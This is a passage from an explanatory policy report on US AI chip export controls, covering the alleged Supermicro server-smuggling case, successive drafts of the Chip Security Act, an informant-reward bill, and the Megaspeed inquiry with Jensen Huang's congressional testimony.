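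The senators' argument about trust was stronger. If company insiders could deceive their own compliance department with forged records, BIS had reason to doubt similar paperwork in licence applications. But that argument supports inspecting chips after delivery or requiring them to report their location, and it applies even more to licence-free sales than to licensed ones. Tom's Hardware linked the letter to the Chip Security Act, and a House committee voted on a rewritten version of that bill soon after the charges.

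### Supermicro's response

On the day the court unsealed the charges, Supermicro stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant and announced that it had put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. A few days later its chief executive, Charles Liang, told investors in a letter published by Supermicro (2026) that the company appeared to be "a victim of the elaborate schemes". By then Liaw had resigned from the board.

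In April Supermicro (2026) confirmed that two independent directors were leading an investigation with an outside law firm. The investigators, who finished on 20 August, reviewed the transactions in the indictment and a selection of other sales of restricted products. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the investigators found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme, or that the company had sold controlled products to banned customers. Supermicro dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company rules. It also announced changes to its compliance programme, which it called a "continued enhancement" (Supermicro, 2026).

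The finding about "current" managers did not cover Liaw, who had already left. The finding about banned customers is consistent with the charges, since prosecutors allege that Supermicro sold the servers to Company-1, which then sent them on. Supermicro published few details of its investigators' findings. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, summed up the announcement as "nothing to see here".

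Supermicro's 2024 internal review is another reason for caution. After the company's auditor resigned, a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to evade the controls or knew of any diversion. Court records suggest that the alleged scheme was running at the time. If so, either the sample missed it or the false paperwork deceived the reviewer. Liaw had also left the company once before, during an accounting scandal over which Supermicro settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for $17.5 million in 2020, and rejoined the board in December 2023.

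Government investigations continued after Supermicro closed its own. The grand jury in New York had asked for documents about the defendants, and the SEC had requested records on customers, including the one in the indictment. Taiwanese authorities had detained four Supermicro employees for questioning in July. On 13 November, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry disclosed that it was also investigating and complained of limited cooperation from Supermicro, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Supermicro replied that it had been responsive to Singapore and had cooperated fully with the American and Taiwanese authorities.

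## Spring 2026: the rewritten Chip Security Act and rewards for informants

On 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro charges, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. The vote sent the bill to the full House, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. ZDNet Korea (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described the charges as the decisive trigger. The charges probably explain the timing of the vote but not the contents of the bill, since the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), which predates them by eight months, already had a one-year deadline, audits and a waiver.

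Huizenga prepared another version, dated 28 June 2026, as an amendment to the House's defence bill. It differs from the committee's text in only a few phrases, but some of them determine whether Commerce is required or only permitted to act.

### What changed between the texts

| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee's text, March 2026 | Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year, after a report to Congress (210 days) and a draft rule (270 days) |
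| What a check must show | Where the chip is | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | The same, as far as Commerce's own report recommends |
| Accepted mechanisms | Location verification by software, firmware, hardware or physical means | Audits, attestations, timed messages ("pings") or other methods | The same; may differ by region and by company |
| Reporting duty | Licence holders report credible information about a wrong place, wrong user or tampering | Final rule must require a report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is in order | Final rule "may include" such a duty |
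| Study of better mechanisms | Within one year; Commerce must impose those it judges appropriate | Within two years; Commerce may impose them | Within two years, then yearly for three years; Commerce may impose them |
| Waiver | None | Commerce may waive requirements that would harm US competitiveness | Three conditions and 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Kill switches, geofencing, hardware changes | No clause | Commerce need not require remote shutdown or location tracking | Commerce need not require any of the three |

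The biggest change is in what the seller has to prove. Under the May 2025 bill, every covered chip needed a mechanism that verified its location. The committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), requires only a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. The June text defines these destinations as countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce adds. A seller would not have to know which building a chip is in, as long as it could rule out these countries.

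The reporting duty became stricter in March and then optional in June. Under the May 2025 bill, a licence holder had to report only after obtaining "credible information" that something was wrong. The committee's March version required a report whenever a mechanism failed to rule out that a chip had gone to a destination of concern, after the company had reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A chip that stopped responding could therefore have triggered a report. In the June text, the final rule "may include" this duty, so Commerce could leave it out.

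ZDNet Korea wrote that the committee's bill would also require reports when a chip changes hands without permission. But the clause Rehman quotes mentions only tampering and diversion to a destination of concern. Under that clause, a company that passed its chips to an unauthorised user in the same country might not have to report it.

The June text also applies the main requirement, verification, only as far as it is consistent with recommendations that Commerce would send to Congress 210 days after enactment. The committee's version demanded verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce's recommendations must be technically feasible and cost-effective, and must preserve American leadership in technology. An administration that disliked tracking could recommend only yearly audits, and Congress would need to pass another law to demand more.

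If the president signed the June text on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have to send Congress its report by 30 July, publish a draft rule by 28 September and issue a final rule by 1 January 2028. That would leave 95 days for public comment and revisions.

Rehman calculates that better mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, since Commerce would have two years for the study and two more to act on it. They might never become compulsory, because Commerce "may" impose them, so the second two-year period reads more like a limit on Commerce's power than a deadline.

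But the rewriting strengthened the bill in some places. Under the 2025 text, Commerce could demand information for its register of chips only from people with a licence or other authorisation. The U.S. House text of June 2026 extends this power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding a chip that goes abroad. This would include the distributor in South-East Asia who bought servers without a licence. The June text also covers more classification numbers, although it exempts ordinary processors, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centres. Keeping the register remains optional.

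Under the June text, Commerce could use the waiver only after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and making three findings: that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had failed to deal with foreign chips that escape the requirements. It would also have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days before using the waiver, whereas the July 2025 draft required only seven days' notice.

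The kill switch clause still does not forbid kill switches, and the June text preserves all of Commerce's other powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

The June text adds a requirement that the Secretary of Defense report within 180 days, and every year after that, on how the Chinese military's Rocket Force uses AI and exploits American and allied chips. Most of the debate has been about how many chips reached China, and there is much less public evidence about what the military does with them.

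### A data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company near Kuala Lumpur runs 10,000 covered chips in 1,250 servers of eight chips each. The servers are worth about $310 million at $31,000 per chip, the price that Epoch AI's figures imply for Supermicro's machines. The company bought them from a distributor without needing a US licence. One weekend it sends 50 of the servers, with 400 chips, to Shenzhen, where the new owner keeps them off any network that a checking server can reach.

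Under the May 2025 bill, every chip would have needed a location check before it was exported. Most likely, the company would have had to keep its chips connected so they could respond to timed messages from a server in Singapore. After the weekend, 400 of the 10,000 chips would not have responded. But probably nobody would have had to tell BIS, because the reporting duty applied to holders of a licence or other authorisation. Even a licence holder could have argued that a missing response is not credible information about where a chip is. BIS would have had to find the problem itself, using its power to verify the location of exported chips.

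Under the committee's text, what the company had to do would depend on the method Commerce chose. If Commerce chose timed messages, the 400 chips that did not respond would eventually be reported to BIS unless the company could bring them back online. If Commerce accepted an audit, an auditor would visit the site and count servers. A careful count would find 1,200 instead of 1,250, unless the company had filled the gaps with dummies or borrowed machines.

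Under the June text, Commerce could set different rules for different companies. It might demand timed messages from the Malaysian company but accept a signed count, or attestation, from an American cloud provider nearby. The attestation clause, written mainly for American firms, requires the American company or its subsidiaries to keep continuous control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. Other entities that Commerce considers reliable may also attest, but the clause does not adapt the requirement of American control to them, so it is unclear whether the Malaysian company could use this method.

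The missing 400 chips might then go unreported, since Commerce could have left out the reporting duty. BIS could still order the distributor, the data centre and the building's security firm to supply information for a register. If it discovered the diversion, it could impose the usual penalties under the Export Control Reform Act, which the June text also applies to violations of its own requirements. For 400 chips worth $12.4 million, a civil fine of twice the transaction's value would be $24.8 million.

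If the 50 servers went instead to a Chinese-owned operator in the Malaysian state of Johor, the sale would break the existing rules, because a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it operates. Yet all 10,000 chips would still respond from Malaysia, which is not under an arms embargo. A timed message would therefore correctly answer the question in the 2026 texts but miss the violation. The older method, an audit at the original site, would catch it, and so could a register that recorded the user of each chip.

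Honest operators would also have to explain missing chips. If 3% of a company's 10,000 chips failed in a year, it would have to account for 300 that it had unplugged, returned to the maker or thrown away. The committee's allowance of reasonable time for checks and repairs would help with faulty software, but the company would still need paperwork for a chip on its way back to a factory in Taiwan.

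None of the three texts would do much about chips that smugglers buy inside the United States. In the Texas case, for example, Hsu bought his chips from an American supplier. The requirements apply when a chip goes abroad, and the June text does not direct Commerce to apply them at home. A smuggler would not install a tracking program before shipping the chips, so the bill would help in such cases only if chipmakers put the check into the firmware of everything they sell, including to American customers.

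### The industry's objections

In early March, before the Supermicro charges, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill. It warned against rushing to legislate "complex, costly, and unproven security features" that could reduce the world's trust in American chips. It also argued that this would hurt exports of American AI technology, which the administration wanted to promote. It added that its members already worked with the authorities to detect diversion and were ready to discuss other approaches with Congress.

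Those objections are partly about technology. Researchers have tested timed messages very little, but NBC News reported in June 2026 that Nvidia's location software could meet some of the bill's requirements. The sponsors responded by accepting familiar methods as well. According to ZDNet Korea, the committee's bill lets existing security practices count as chip security mechanisms. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga described the bill as "scaling up best security practices" and said it benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical help.

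In the same release, Moolenaar said the bill would advance the president's AI Action Plan "by implementing location verification". But the text approved that day would let Commerce meet its duty with audits alone. This difference may have helped the bill win every vote, since members who wanted tracking and members who wanted a light burden on sellers could both support it.

The objection about security holes is most convincing against the original bill. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location checks could make American chips, and the systems in allied countries that run on them, less secure. Under the 2026 texts, a company that used audits would add no code to its chips. Commerce would also have to prioritize reducing confidentiality and security risks when planning improved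 mechanisms.

The protection has become slightly weaker, though. The July 2025 draft did not direct Commerce to require any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. By June 2026 the clause covered only mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" it. Any program that answers outside messages adds some risk, so opponents could have cited the earlier wording to reject them all. The new wording leaves room to argue about how much risk is too much.

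The commercial objection to the bill is that foreign customers would buy from other suppliers. *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece published in Dataquest India shortly before the vote, accepts that companies may have good business reasons to verify where chips are. But it argues that a government mandate would make Washington appear to be tightening its control over American AI technology, and that buyers would begin to doubt the products' reliability and privacy. NBC News reported that some chip companies also told lawmakers the bill would unduly restrict their sales abroad.

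China's internet regulator had already used the tracking proposals against Nvidia in July 2025, but a buyer in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia may react differently. To give up American chips, such a buyer would need a good alternative. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026) cites Chris McGuire's estimate that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If he is right, few customers who need the strongest chips would switch suppliers because of an audit, though some who could manage with weaker chips might.

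The sponsors also made concessions here. The June text would let Commerce impose lighter checks in allied countries and require it to explain how the rules apply where national laws restrict sending data abroad. But a country given stricter checks than its neighbour might resent that more than a uniform rule.

The May 2025 text covered everything under the listed classification numbers, so industry complaints about its breadth were reasonable when the bill came out, even if the sponsors meant to regulate only the powerful GPUs in AI data centres. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that the bill's proponents say its scope was always limited to those chips.

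In June, several technology companies that sell location technology, including GeoComply, signed a letter supporting the bill. A mandate would benefit these firms and impose costs on chipmakers. Nvidia responded mildly to the committee's vote, telling reporters that it worked closely with customers and the government on compliance as export controls expanded. Huizenga said that some companies claimed not to have known about smuggling, but that diversion remained an unsolved problem.

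### Audits on a known date

Other critics thought the sponsors had conceded too much. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits, because an operator that knows when auditors are coming can bring the missing machines back, or borrow others, before the visit. She points out that nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones.

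The Supermicro charges support her view, since the defendants allegedly prepared dummy servers for both an audit and a government inspection. The word "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, and Commerce could require them in its rule, but neither 2026 text obliges it to.

How the auditor picks the machines also matters. In the Malaysian example, an auditor can discover that 50 of the 1,250 servers are missing without checking them all. If the auditor picks 100 serial numbers at random and asks to see each machine, the chance of finding none missing is less than 2%. If the company chooses which 100 to show, or the auditor only reads the labels, that chance could be close to 100%. An audit could also combine both methods by having each selected chip sign a message on the spot, which a dummy could not do.

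Rehman also considers the deadlines too long and asks American readers to press Commerce to act well before them. She assumes that industry pressure, mainly from SIA, extended them. That is possible, but the deadlines were extended in the summer of 2025, when the sponsors were also making several other concessions, and none of the drafts explains the change.

There is a practical case for allowing a year, because Avellar and Grunewald thought companies would need about that long to introduce timed checks. With only 180 days, Commerce would have had to write its rule while Nvidia was still finishing the software. But audits and attestations need much less preparation, so Commerce could require them within months and add electronic checks later. The June text allows this because its deadlines are the latest dates on which Commerce may act.

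### The cost and the work at BIS

*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate published by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) on 1 May, puts the cost of the committee's version of the bill at $12 million from 2026 to 2031. BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $2.4 million a year in total, which is about the price of ten of Supermicro's eight-GPU servers.

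The figure covers only the government's costs, not the costs to companies, which SIA complained would be high. CBO also concluded that the bill would not impose a private-sector mandate costing more than the 2026 threshold of $214 million a year. But that calculation leaves out most of the cost of fitting chips with a security mechanism. CBO reasoned that exporters of controlled chips already need licences and nobody is entitled to one, so a new condition for getting or keeping a licence does not count as a mandate under the budget rules.

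CBO counted only the duty of companies without a licence to give Commerce information on request, and it expected them to have that information already. It seems to have overlooked licence-free sales, such as the one to the Malaysian company, where the duty to use a mechanism would be new and would not come with a licence. The real cost to the industry could still be small, but CBO did not estimate it.

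CBO also expects BIS to refuse more licences if the bill becomes law, but the sponsors had raised the possibility of looser controls. Both could happen, because Commerce could relax the rules for buyers who accept checks and refuse licences to those who do not. The committee's bill would make the extra work certain, but any relaxation would depend on later decisions.

CBO expected the ten extra employees to write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress, and did not list inspections abroad among their duties. If Commerce relied on audits, companies or outside auditors would have to carry out most of them, and BIS would read the results. Ten people could not visit every large data centre in South-East Asia. They would have to decide which reports to investigate, and under the committee's text every chip that went too long without sending a signal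 could lead to a report.

FDD Action sees this as an argument for the bill. It contends that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling on the scale of $1 billion in three months unless companies have the technology to detect possible diversion and a legal duty to report it. The argument is strong if the reports identify a few hundred missing chips at one site, but weaker if BIS is flooded with reports about broken network cards. The June text would let Commerce avoid receiving so many reports by dropping the reporting duty. It also provides no money for enforcement, so BIS would depend on Congress's yearly budget decisions to hire anyone new.

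FDD Action also cites the chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that were found in a Huawei processor. The bill would not have caught those, because it exempts companies that only make chips to other firms' designs, and a location check on finished Nvidia servers cannot find a processor that Huawei designed.

### Paying informants

In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, under which BIS would pay people who report illegal chip exports. The House Select Committee on China had proposed such payments a year earlier in its DeepSeek report. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the bill, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, co-sponsored it. In support of the bill, Rounds's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks that had each handled transactions worth more than $100 million. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*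 reports that the bill then went to the House.

Under the bill, BIS would have 120 days to open a secure online platform for reports. An informant whose original information led to a successful case would receive between 10% and 30% of the fines the government collected. People linked to terrorism or on sanctions lists could not claim rewards, and federal employees could not claim them for information they learned through their duties. Fines for export violations would finance the programme through a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund.

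The reward for a $10 million fine would therefore be $1 million to $3 million. Commerce can impose a civil fine of up to twice a transaction's value, so a $5 million shipment could lead to a fine of that size. At $31,000 per chip, such a shipment would contain about 160 chips, or 20 servers. An employee who reported a single server worth $250,000 could receive $50,000 to $150,000 if BIS imposed the maximum fine of $500,000.

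The reward depends on the amount collected, so if a company owed $10 million but paid only $2 million before it collapsed, the informant would receive $200,000 to $600,000. A shell company in Malaysia might pay nothing, and its owner might be out of reach. Large sellers and established distributors can pay, so the rewards would be most attractive to people who work for them, such as a salesman who suspects diversion.

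The alleged Supermicro scheme shows why informants could be useful. A warehouse worker could have told investigators who moved the servers and where, which a tracking system could not. The two measures would work well together, because BIS would have reason to investigate when a chip stops responding, and an informant may be able to explain what happened.

BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a report that it judged credible, and update the informant every 30 days while the investigation remained open. Because BIS would decide which reports were credible, it would not have to investigate weak ones, but a busy office could also use that discretion to keep its caseload down.

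The rewards could create a lot of work for BIS. It announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over one recent 12-month period. If every case had come from informants and all the money had counted as fines, they would have been owed between $42 million and $126 million. Rewards on that scale would attract reports from real witnesses, but also from rivals with a grudge and people who had misunderstood an ordinary sale. BIS staff would have to sort through these reports, and the ten employees in CBO's estimate are for the other bill.

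The bill would also keep informants' identities confidential and bar employers from dismissing, harassing or discriminating against employees who lawfully report violations. The ban on reprisals should most help people who work in the United States, because it may be hard to enforce in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Taiwan, where many of the people who load, unpack and relabel diverted servers work. Confidentiality and the size of the reward would probably matter more to those workers, since they might need to live on the reward if their employers identified them.

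## November 2026: the Megaspeed inquiry and Congress's questioning of Nvidia

Prosecutors in the Supermicro case treated Nvidia as a supplier whose chips others had allegedly smuggled. In November 2026 Congress began to question Nvidia itself about its dealings with Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore.

### A customer in Singapore

Megaspeed International is a neocloud with data centres in South-East Asia. According to International Business Times' *Megaspeed International*, the company registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, a name it shared with a gaming firm in Shenzhen, and became Megaspeed in March 2023. Little about it suggests a large business. When the news agency AFP rang the number on its website, the person who answered said it was a residential line. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* notes that Megaspeed's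 LinkedIn page lists two to ten employees.

According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates between 2023 and November 2025, making it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. At $31,000 per chip, roughly the price in Supermicro's machines, that would buy nearly 150,000 chips. The New York Times used trade records to reach a figure of at least $4.8 billion for a sister company in Malaysia between June 2024 and February 2026. The two figures overlap, so they can't be added together. They cover what the group bought, but don't show where the machines went afterwards.

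The main suspicion is that some of Megaspeed's chips went on to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had rented computing power to Alibaba, which the chip rules generally allowed until November 2026. Some lawmakers also ask who really owns the company, because it would have needed licences for its chips if it had a Chinese parent company. Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced the Chip Security Act, has described Megaspeed as a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

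Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was Megaspeed's managing director from March to November 2023. American officials described her as its chief executive when they interviewed her in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, but it did not tell The Straits Times what job she had held after she stepped down as managing director.

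Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over the previous six months had found "no evidence of any violations". Some outlets, including Mint in *Jensen Huang controversy*, reprinted this 11-month-old statement in November 2026 as a reply to the new reports. On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed said it had also hired an American law firm to review its compliance and make a full inventory of its GPUs. An independent count that matched the imports would be strong evidence in its favour, as long as the auditors checked for dummy servers of the kind described in the Supermicro charges.

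### The American and Singaporean investigations

The Justice and Commerce departments described the American inquiry in a joint statement on 17 November (Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce opened it in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents checked Megaspeed's site with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang (Business Today, *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*).

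The statement also made Nvidia's earlier comments look incomplete. By 5 November a spokesperson had told CNBC that Nvidia investigated and debunked the claims of diversion in 2025, according to RedState's *GOP Chairmen Want Answers From Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2026). The spokesperson's claims that Nvidia had found no smuggling and had a proper working relationship with Megaspeed are hard to reconcile with the "no sell" list. Jensen Huang later explained that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on the list after the customer blocked some inspections of shipments. A seller can refuse such a customer without proof of smuggling, but Nvidia had not mentioned the listing, which lawmakers would most have wanted to know about.

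It is also unclear how many sales the "no sell" list stopped. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards, and asked whether the list covered its subsidiaries. The trade records behind the $4.8 billion figure run to February 2026, eight months after Nvidia's decision. Nvidia can refuse to sell to a customer, but server makers and distributors may already hold its chips, and only the government can forbid all of them to supply that customer.

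Singapore's police confirmed on 30 October 2026 that they were still investigating Megaspeed for "suspected breaches of our domestic laws". The country's authorities had held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while seeking American help to trace servers. Two people familiar with the case described limited cooperation from Washington. That account comes from *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), another article on the conservative site RedState.

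### Letters, a resignation and a return

Congress's questions began after the New York Times reported on 29 October that American officials suspected Chinese intelligence of targeting Jensen Huang through Alice Huang. On 4 November three Republican chairmen, Brian Mast of the Foreign Affairs Committee, John Moolenaar of the China committee and Rick Crawford of the Intelligence Committee, asked Jensen Huang for a closed briefing on his dealings with her and on Nvidia's protection against espionage. They called her "a publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Seek Closed-Door Briefing From Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that their letter did not accuse Jensen Huang or Nvidia of wrongdoing.

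Jensen Huang told employees on 8 November that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and reports identified the woman as Alice Huang. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation the same day, saying it had no reason to believe the affair had compromised national security or company secrets. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November. He later testified that the relationship had lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, so it was under way when Commerce asked Nvidia for its records and when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed.

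The spying claim is unproven. China's foreign ministry called it "unsubstantiated" and a smear on 9 November. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion, according to Business Today. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that CNN found American officials disagreeing about the evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her.

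The inquiries continued after his resignation. The same evening, the three chairmen sent a second request, which gave him until 8 p.m. the next day to agree to an interview "or a subpoena will be issued" (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Congress had found it much harder to reach him five months earlier, when the invitation came from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, who could not compel him to attend.

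| Witness | Who asked, and when | For what | Result by 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Warren, 4 June | Senate hearing, 11 June | Declined, and offered a tour of Nvidia's headquarters |
| Jensen Huang | Mast, Moolenaar and Crawford, 4 November | Closed briefing, 18 November | Replaced by the request of 12 November |
| Jensen Huang | The same three, 12 November | Closed interview, 1 December | Attended |
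| Tim Teter | The same three, 12 November | Closed interview, 2 December | Attended |
| Jensen Huang | Tim Scott, chairman of Senate Banking, 12 November | Public hearing, 3 December | Testified |
| Jensen Huang | Crawford, 2 December | Classified hearing, 9 December | Requested |

The chairmen also called the affair "a prime example" of why Congress should add four export-control bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, to the defence bill (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang*, 2026). They had not yet questioned anyone from Nvidia. A Chinese analyst quoted by the state-run Global Times (2026) described the hearings as a way of creating urgency for new restrictions. He had a point about the timing, but the Chip Security Act was more than a year old by then and the AI OVERWATCH Act nearly a year old,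 and their sponsors had wanted them long before Alice Huang was publicly known.

Nvidia's board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring Jensen Huang back, and set up a committee to oversee export compliance. Six days later the board reinstated him. According to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*, the company cited President Trump's support and assurances from senior officials that Huang's return posed no risk to national security. Trump had said publicly that he wanted Huang to get a second chance, and Huang testified that Trump had phoned him twice after he resigned.

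Members of Congress disagreed about Huang's reinstatement. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican who had voted against the AI OVERWATCH Act in committee, saw no great problem with it if Huang had not broken the law. Dan Meuser, a Pennsylvania Republican, said he had lost all trust in Huang. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, thought it should depend on whether Huang had known that anyone was smuggling controlled chips, according to a Voice of America report relayed by China Money Network (2026). Huang addressed that question under oath ten days after he was reinstated.

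### What Huang conceded and denied

Mast and Moolenaar were dissatisfied with the closed House interview on 1 December, which lasted more than 11 hours. Mast told reporters that Huang had shown "a willful blindness" to the connection between his chips and national security, and that the most common answers were "I do not recall" and "I don't know".

Teter gave his interview the next day. Mast compared Nvidia's controls to those of a company making chips for video games, and lawmakers said Teter had contradicted Jensen Huang. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, gave one example. He said Teter testified that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China, which Jensen Huang had not mentioned. That omission is less serious than a false answer. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports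 that Nvidia declined to comment. Both interviews were closed, so the public has only the lawmakers' descriptions of the rest of the testimony.

At the public Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," reversing his denial of May 2025. Supporters of tracking had wanted this concession for a year and a half.

He blamed the length of the supply chain, saying the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) also reports that he insisted Nvidia had followed every export law and had never knowingly diverted its technology. His description fits the Supermicro charges. It is also the best argument for the Chip Security Act, because if a seller cannot track chips beyond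 its own customers, someone has to check the machines at the end of the chain.

Huang's denial was narrower. He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them or would do so, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. The legal standard under export law is lower than belief, since officials can treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as a sign of knowledge. Mast's accusation of "willful blindness" comes close to that standard, but it was political, and prosecutors would need evidence about particular sales and what the employees who made them knew at the time.

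Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had sent chips to China. He denied giving Alice Huang sensitive information and said he did not believe she was a spy. He acknowledged that he had told neither the board nor the government about the relationship.

Senators from both parties criticized Huang. Scott told him he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*) and said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant records. Warren said Huang had lied repeatedly about sales to China, and Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said he had sold out his country to keep the share price high. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican,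 wanted the committee to subpoena Nvidia's directors. Huang told the senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", and promised better safeguards. Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had announced compulsory tracking for some foreign customers.

Prosecutors have not accused him or the company of a crime. Reuters, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that the Justice Department had sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations and was treating Nvidia as a witness, not a target. That was prosecutors' view at the beginning of December. It doesn't clear Nvidia, and it can change as they read the documents.

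### Who held up the inquiry?

On 9 November the New York Times reported that Commerce's inquiry into Megaspeed had halted after Nvidia intervened, and Bloomberg published a similar report. Two days later Warren and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, wrote to Commerce, the State Department and the White House, demanding that all three preserve their records and confirm by 17 November that they had given orders to do so. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), says only that officials "reportedly" transferred the inquiry to the Justice Department and then altered it.

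The known contacts date from August 2025. Teter approached Commerce's investigators after they had declined a meeting, and told them that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had led him to believe Nvidia could speak with them. The senators also asked for records of a reported call between Teter and Kessler about the detention of a Megaspeed executive in Singapore. According to RedState's account of a New York Times report, the Justice Department later asked Commerce's agents to pause their work. Commerce says its agents followed procedure.

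Those facts are compatible with either improper pressure or an ordinary handover. Prosecutors who take over a case often ask other agencies to stand back so that parallel interviews don't spoil the evidence. A company that has received a request for records also has legitimate reasons to talk to the people who sent it. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing who asked for the pause, when, and whether Nvidia's calls came up. The joint statement of 17 November does not mention the August contacts or when the Justice Department took over.

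Commerce's long delay in adding Megaspeed to the Entity List is harder to explain. The department could hardly have been trying to avoid alerting the company, since agents had interviewed its chief executive in June 2025. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted Megaspeed listed for months. "Commerce BIS has the pen," he added, an unusually open attack by one cabinet member on another's department. He also asked whether Nvidia had known its client and had made a robust effort to avoid selling to "pass-through shell companies".

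Commerce listed Megaspeed on 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Huang and 17 months after that interview. It also listed six related firms, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. A person familiar with the arrangement told reporters that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing power, and had taken some of their assets as security. The person said such prepayments are common in the industry. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and promised to fight it, saying Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*.

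BIS cited a significant risk of diversion, so the listing does not establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything. It binds every supplier of American goods, which closes the gap left by Nvidia's own list. Ricketts said Commerce still had to explain why it took so long. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the listing "does not absolve Commerce from answering to Congress". House Democrats had already opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of the case.

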